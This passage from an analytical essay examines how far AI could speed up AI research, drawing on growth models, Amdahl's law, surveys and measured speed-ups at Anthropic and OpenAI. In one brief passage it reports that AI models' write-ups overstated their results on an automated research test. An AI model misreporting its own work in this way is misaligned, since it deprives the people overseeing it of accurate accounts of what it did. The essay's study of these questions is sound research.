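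In the discussion below the essay, Newman gave an example with 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is vastly better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40 more, but little or no better at the other ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original time, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Greenblatt replied that Newman had misread the milestones in *AI 2027*. By definition, the superhuman AI researcher is at least as good as the best human at whatever would otherwise hold up the work, and it thinks 30 times faster. Even if it has no other advantage in the ten hardest activities, it completes them 30 times faster, so the limit in Newman's example rises from 100 to 3,000. Newman agreed that his point about Amdahl's law came mostly from misunderstanding the milestones. He still disagreed about timing, doubting that AI would become so broadly capable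 as quickly as the forecast expects.

Amdahl's law is still useful for working out what a given multiplier requires. If AI speeds up part of the work only 30 times, that part can have taken at most 3% of the original time for the overall multiplier to reach 1,000, and at most 0.003% for it to reach a million. A company can make its AIs think more than 30 times faster than humans, but it can't speed up a training run that much on a fixed number of chips. Greenblatt therefore thinks the whole dispute is about compute. He compares AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster, would surely speed up progress more than 1,000 times. Anyone who expects a smaller speed-up in AI research has to attribute it to the shortage of experiments.

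### Whether better taste gets around the shortage

Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, Greenblatt thinks that better research taste could make up for much of the shortage. He guesses that the best employee of an AI company uses compute 10 times as effectively as the median one. An AI two such gaps above the best employee would get 100 times as much from the same chips, and he considers it reasonable to extrapolate that far. His gap of 10 is larger than either figure in Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, 6.25 for taste and engineering together and 3.25 for taste alone.

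If unlimited labour gives a multiplier of 15, taste has to improve 67-fold to raise it to 1,000 and 67,000-fold to raise it to a million. A simple model of choosing experiments gives some idea of whether that is possible. It assumes that the value of possible experiments is lognormally distributed, and that the best human chooses from 1,000 ideas using predictions that correlate at 0.5 with the logarithm of their true value. The table shows how much more valuable an AI's typical choice would be than the best human's if the AI predicted every result perfectly.

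| Value of an experiment one standard deviation better | Perfect choice among the same 1,000 ideas | Perfect choice among 1,000,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times higher | 5 times | 26 times |
| 10 times higher | 42 times | About 1,700 times |

On these assumptions, a multiplier of 1,000 needs both a very wide spread of values and a far longer list of ideas than people consider. For a multiplier of a million, one standard deviation would have to make an experiment about 31 times more valuable. The calculation covers only the choice of experiments, and an AI could also design them better or learn more from the results. But it shows that taste has its own ceiling. That ceiling depends on how much better the best available idea is than the one a good human would pick, and nobody has measured this difference.

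An AI that predicted the results of experiments perfectly would have no reason to run them. The upper limit of taste is therefore doing research without experiments, and how close an AI could get to that limit depends on how much of AI research a mind could work out in advance.

Taste may also need experiments to improve. Researchers develop much of their judgement by seeing what works, and that experience loses value as the field moves on to new methods. A company with a multiplier of 1,000 would have a thousandth of the experiment compute for each step forward, so its AIs would have much less experience with each new method than human researchers would have had at the same stage. They would have to learn far more from each experiment just to keep their judgement up to date.

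### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project built its December 2025 model around this question. In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the output of experiments, which depends on coding labour and compute. Scarce compute therefore limits how much extra coding labour can add, and most of the later acceleration has to come from better taste.

Taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves faster than further software gains become harder to make. In the median case, each doubling of effective compute raises AI's research taste by a factor of 2^0.248, but the same improvement in software makes the next one harder by a factor of 2^0.315. Progress therefore slows, and each doubling of the multiplier takes about 20% longer than the one before if the company gets no extra compute or coding labour. Taste improves fast enough to keep progress accelerating in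 38% of the simulations, and in 17% the acceleration is at least as strong as in the original *AI 2027* forecast.

The rate of improvement in taste is the main reason the new model is less aggressive than the old one. AI Futures Project estimated this rate from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other tasks. That is a weak basis because the time AI takes to cross that range varies widely between tasks.

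The next table compares the models by how the time needed to double the multiplier changes. It assumes that the first doubling, from 25 to 50, takes three months and that the doubling time changes in the same way from each doubling to the next.

| Model | Time for each doubling, against the one before | From 25 to 1,000 | From 25 to 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast | About 70% | 8 months | 10 months |
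| Forethought, r = 1.2 | 89% | 13 months | 23 months |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | 120% | 2 years | 19 years |

At 70%, the step from 1,000 to a million takes less than two months, and without a limit the multiplier would become infinite soon afterwards. That explains how the writers of *AI 2027* could treat the height of the plateau as unimportant to their story. At 120%, the multiplier never stops rising either, but a million is so far away that the story would need a different cause, such as a huge increase in compute. (The middle row is too optimistic, because r falls over time in Forethought's model.)

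These rates determine when the multiplier reaches a given level, but only a limit on software or taste can permanently stop the multiplier from growing. AI Futures Project includes an explicit limit on taste, so that AI approaches the limits of intelligence gradually. It omits that limit when calculating the 20% and 38% figures, on the grounds that the limit usually slows the path to superintelligence only somewhat.

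In the model's median case, a tenfold increase in effective compute improves taste about 1.8 times, well below Davidson's ratio of 4 and a little below the 2.2 he got from the survey. If AI begins with the taste of the company's human researchers, Forethought's 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of room for improvement would make its taste about 30 to 9,000 times better. Another factor of 15 from unlimited coding would bring the multiplier to between about 460 and 140,000, or about 8,000 at the midpoint of 11 orders of magnitude. The limit on taste would lower these figures, especially the highest. But a plateau above 1,000 is compatible even with a model whose median case never accelerates by taste alone, as long as software has enough room to improve.

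The model's developers do not fully trust it. Kokotajlo calls it the best existing model of how AI might speed up its own development, but trusts it less for what happens after automation than for when automation arrives. He expects arguments about how to build such models to matter more than better estimates of their inputs, and he wants to examine whether steps that must happen one after another could become a bottleneck. Lifland forecasts faster progress than the model does. He raised the chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

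### When compute keeps growing

Most companies won't hold their compute fixed. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much automation speeds up software progress when r is below 1 and compute keeps growing exponentially. Progress then settles at a steady pace, because more chips keep adding both AI researchers and experiments. If r stays at 0.8 and the human workforce grew half as fast as compute before automation, the Davidson–Houlden equations give a lasting pace about 7 times as fast as before automation. If r is 0.5, the pace is about 2.7 times as fast.

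This steady pace is the closest these models come to a true plateau in speed, and it's far below 1,000. It depends on exponential growth in chips, which can't continue indefinitely, and on software staying far from its limit.

METR's simplified version of the AI Futures Model also includes growing compute. Most of its simulations show research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, even though it leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman taste. This range doesn't directly support a multiplier of about 1,000, because it counts the effect of extra chips, which the multiplier excludes. The model also assumes that current trends will continue for almost a decade, and its prediction that AI will do more than 99% of AI research by late 2032 depends on that assumption.

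## Speed-ups and research skill measured in AI laboratories

By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators had published enough data to give growth models a rough starting point. AI seems to have nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the company outsiders have studied most closely. Published speed-up figures range from 1.04 to 8, largely because they measure different things. Coding speed covers only writing software, while research labour also includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. So far, overall progress has probably sped up less than either, because it also depends on compute for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give a company more chips.

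### Coding speed and research labour

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether open-source developers could use AI on each task. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster. From newer data, METR (2026) estimated a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which it considers too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part.

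Anthropic's own staff gave much higher estimates. In an April 2026 survey, the geometric mean was a 4x gain in coding speed, up from 1.25x seven months earlier. Considering both sources, Kokotajlo put the gain at 2x. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for research labour as a whole.

One reason for the gap is that people can be wrong even about whether AI sped them up at all, as the early trial showed. They may think of the tasks where AI helped most, or count work they would never have done by hand. The groups also differed. Anthropic's staff had early access to some of the strongest models, and METR's volunteers probably included too few enthusiasts. The true speed-up at an AI company therefore probably lies between the two estimates.

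METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The trend in such surveys may be more reliable than the level, because a constant tendency to exaggerate would affect every round. The reported gain above normal speed grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3, which is hard to explain by growing enthusiasm alone.

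Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output. If researchers spent half their time coding before they had agents, and code and other work contribute equally to the value of research, 8 times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. However, AI tends to write longer code. Developers in METR's early trial added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though this estimate is very imprecise. Correcting for the extra length lowers the increase in output from 2.8 times to about 2.1 times, and discounting code of little value lowers it further.

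Greenblatt has suggested that progress rises roughly as research labour to the power of 0.55. The table applies that rule, together with Kwa's assumption about coding time, to each figure. Every row except Greenblatt's assumes that AI helps only with coding.

| Evidence | Coding speed or output | Research labour | Software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's newer developer data | 1.04 to 1.2 times | 1.02 to 1.1 times | 1.01 to 1.05 times |
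| Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Greenblatt's estimate | | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Code merged at Anthropic | 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |

Even the most dramatic coding figure shrinks to less than a doubling of progress.

### The pace of progress at Anthropic

A more direct measure is how quickly a company's models improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

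According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

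The figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, and it includes progress from hardware. Suppose that hardware supplied half of the old pace and still contributes the same amount, and that AI caused 80% of the increase. If the old pace is 1, software now advances at 1.4, of which AI accounts for 0.72. People alone would manage 0.68, so the progress multiplier would be 1.4 divided by 0.68, or about 2.1. Under the same assumptions, METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 would give multipliers of 1.4 to 2.8.

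The estimated speed-up from AI has risen quickly. In April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos Preview model, it described the speed-up as well short of a sustained doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), cites later Anthropic documents that give a factor of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. He adds that Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

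The main dispute is about the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of improvement had already roughly doubled in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be responsible. OpenAI had just introduced reasoning models, which it trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Anthropic's doubling, in late 2025, might be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI likewise found that the earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models, and that one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

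The size of Anthropic's models offers another partial explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted well with a single jump at the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. The new slope would still be a substantial acceleration, but less than a doubling.

Much therefore depends on METR's 80%, which outsiders can't check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR did see that evidence, unlike its critics. A multiplier between 1.3 and 2.5 seems a fair reading of everything published so far.

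### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI's data give a much larger number. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, the loss its models reach before reinforcement learning. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

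The sevenfold ratio is inflated because the earlier period was unusually slow, so it doesn't show that AI has made OpenAI's research seven times faster. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI made its progress elsewhere in that time. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). If the two lines run from November 2022 to November 2026, the recent slope is only 3.3 times the average for the whole period.

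A backlog of ideas could explain much of the rest. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, recalls that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during that time, so it had spare compute to catch up with. On this account, ordinary human research plus a few larger training runs would produce the same bend in the curve. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, only that other explanations have to be better than this one.

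A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough. At the rate after February, loss would fall by about 0.12 in nine months. In the Chinchilla formula, lowering Chinchilla's own loss by that much takes roughly 70 times the compute. Two years of software progress at three- to fourfold a year is equivalent to 9 to 16 times the compute. If the hardware available for training grew as fast, the two together would be equivalent to roughly 80 to 250 times the compute, without any help from AI researchers. The formula describes different text and much smaller models, so this shows only that the explanation is plausible.

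Better data may have contributed too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Newer data made training 12 times more efficient, while newer recipes made it only 3.7 times more efficient. AI can help produce or select data, but a company can also buy more data or pay people to write it.

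OpenAI used its own code as the test text, and recent models train more heavily on code, so they might predict that text better without being much better in general. Ivanov tested 19 freely downloadable reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* and found that using code or web text made little difference to his results, so this bias is less likely to be large. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

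Ivanov's main result is that even among models with the same loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. If the same split held at OpenAI and the half that depends on loss had sped up sevenfold, total progress would have sped up about fourfold. The capability indexes show no such speed-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that differences in how well models use longer outputs might explain the discrepancy.

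On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Data from a second company should help separate a general acceleration from events specific to OpenAI, but neither curve shows how fast people would have progressed without AI. Pachocki expects the burst of AI-assisted discoveries in training methods to come as early as 2027, so he doesn't treat the 2026 data as proof that it has already arrived.

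### Whether AI can do the research itself

AI does much worse than its coding record would suggest when it has to come up with the research ideas. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave models a problem that human researchers had recently solved with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had never seen this method, but they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol found a method with 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

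Kirgis and colleagues ran a more open-ended test in July 2026. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave AI agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each, and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both pieces of research.

These samples are very small. An AI that succeeded on half of such projects would fail two in a row a quarter of the time, and Owen and Bye's result comes from a single human invention. However, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. None of the six she tested met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on any of its real work tasks.

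Other tests are more favourable. P-Zero Research has been preparing an evaluation of research taste, and Halstead wrote in August 2026 that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tasks with checkable answers in the preliminary results. The evaluation led Lifland to raise his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves.

AI also does well when it can try many ideas and measure each one. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that runs the experiments language models propose and feeds the results back to them. Within ten rounds, it found a fine-tuning method that brought a model's score to 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method, and it cut the time for a small pretraining run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the ideas often stopped improving early. Reinforcement learning improved the average idea without improving the best one, because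 the models settled on simple proposals.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because an AI could match experts at recognising which of several experiments will work and still be a poor independent researcher. P-Zero tested judgement on questions with known answers, whereas Owen and Bye's models had to find the idea themselves, carry it through and notice when it had failed.

Progress can double while AI fails at whole projects because people at Anthropic still supply much of the direction, and AI carries out their ideas faster. Since the speed-up observed so far comes mostly from labour that people still direct, it provides little evidence about superhuman research taste, on which the case for a very high plateau depends.

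### What a doubling reveals about the ceiling

Every measured speed-up is hundreds of times smaller than 1,000. The data are much more useful for estimating the speed-up's starting point and growth rate than its plateau. They aren't evidence against a high plateau, because a speed-up that eventually reached a million would also have to pass through 2.

For example, Kokotajlo expects AI to be able to replace human programmers once it makes coding about 20 times as fast. If the speed-up is now twofold and the part above normal speed doubles every five months, as he estimates, that would take about 21 months. With the staff survey's fourfold speed-up and a doubling time of 3.5 months, it would take about nine months. Neither calculation covers how the speed-up would change after that.

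Davidson (2026) observes in *Updates from METR report* that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while growth in its training compute did not speed up. This counts against the extreme view that extra research labour barely helps without extra compute. It doesn't test the more moderate view, which he finds more plausible, that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

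The next table shows how little we can infer about higher levels from a doubling. It uses the growth models' general rule for combining thinking and experiments, with equal shares at the start. The second column uses the highest labour figure above.

| Elasticity of substitution | Progress with 2.8 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
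| 0.7 | 1.59 times | 3.7 times | 4.5 times | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 1.66 times | 7.5 times | 17 times | 512 times |
| 0.95 | 1.67 times | 8.7 times | 23 times | About 520,000 times |

Progress today would be almost the same whether the ceiling were 5 or half a million. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains all three values in the second column. A low ceiling would become visible by the time AI had multiplied research labour a hundredfold.

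The earliest sign of a levelling off would be that increases in research labour stop speeding up progress. At an elasticity of 0.7, doubling research labour from 2.8 times the old level would speed up progress by about 28%, but doubling it from a hundred times the old level would add only about 8%. At 0.9, the gain would fall much less, from about 38% to 29%. A company that tracked research labour and the speed of progress for every new model could see this decline well before progress reached its cap.

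To tell whether the research speed-up from AI is levelling off, a company would need to know what its researchers could achieve without the newest AI. Slower progress in loss or benchmark scores isn't enough evidence, because the speed-up can keep growing while progress slows. The company could withhold its latest model from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks and compare them with the rest. If each new model scored higher on tests but saved less research time than its predecessor had, the speed-up would be levelling off. Giving extra compute to randomly chosen projects would show whether a shortage of experiments was the reason.

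Contests with a fixed goal offer a cheaper measurement. Prime Intellect has tested AI agents on one in which the aim is to train a small language model to a set loss in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that needs 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed record is 2,600. Researchers could track how much further each tenfold increase in AI effort lowers the record. But some methods help only in large training runs, so progress that levels off on small models might not level off on large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks companies to publish data on algorithmic progress that would help settle this.

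Research taste needs separate tests, because it would have to supply most of any rise in the speed-up above the low hundreds. Evaluators could ask models to predict the results of unpublished experiments and check whether each generation still improves on the last by as much after passing the best humans. They would need to know the highest score possible given the noise in the results. Otherwise, if scores levelled off, they could mistake a test that had become too easy for a limit on taste. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) already finds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

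Most of this information exists only inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, and that early transparency laws don't focus on such research. A company could therefore reach a plateau, or pass the level where sceptics expected one, long before anyone outside could tell.
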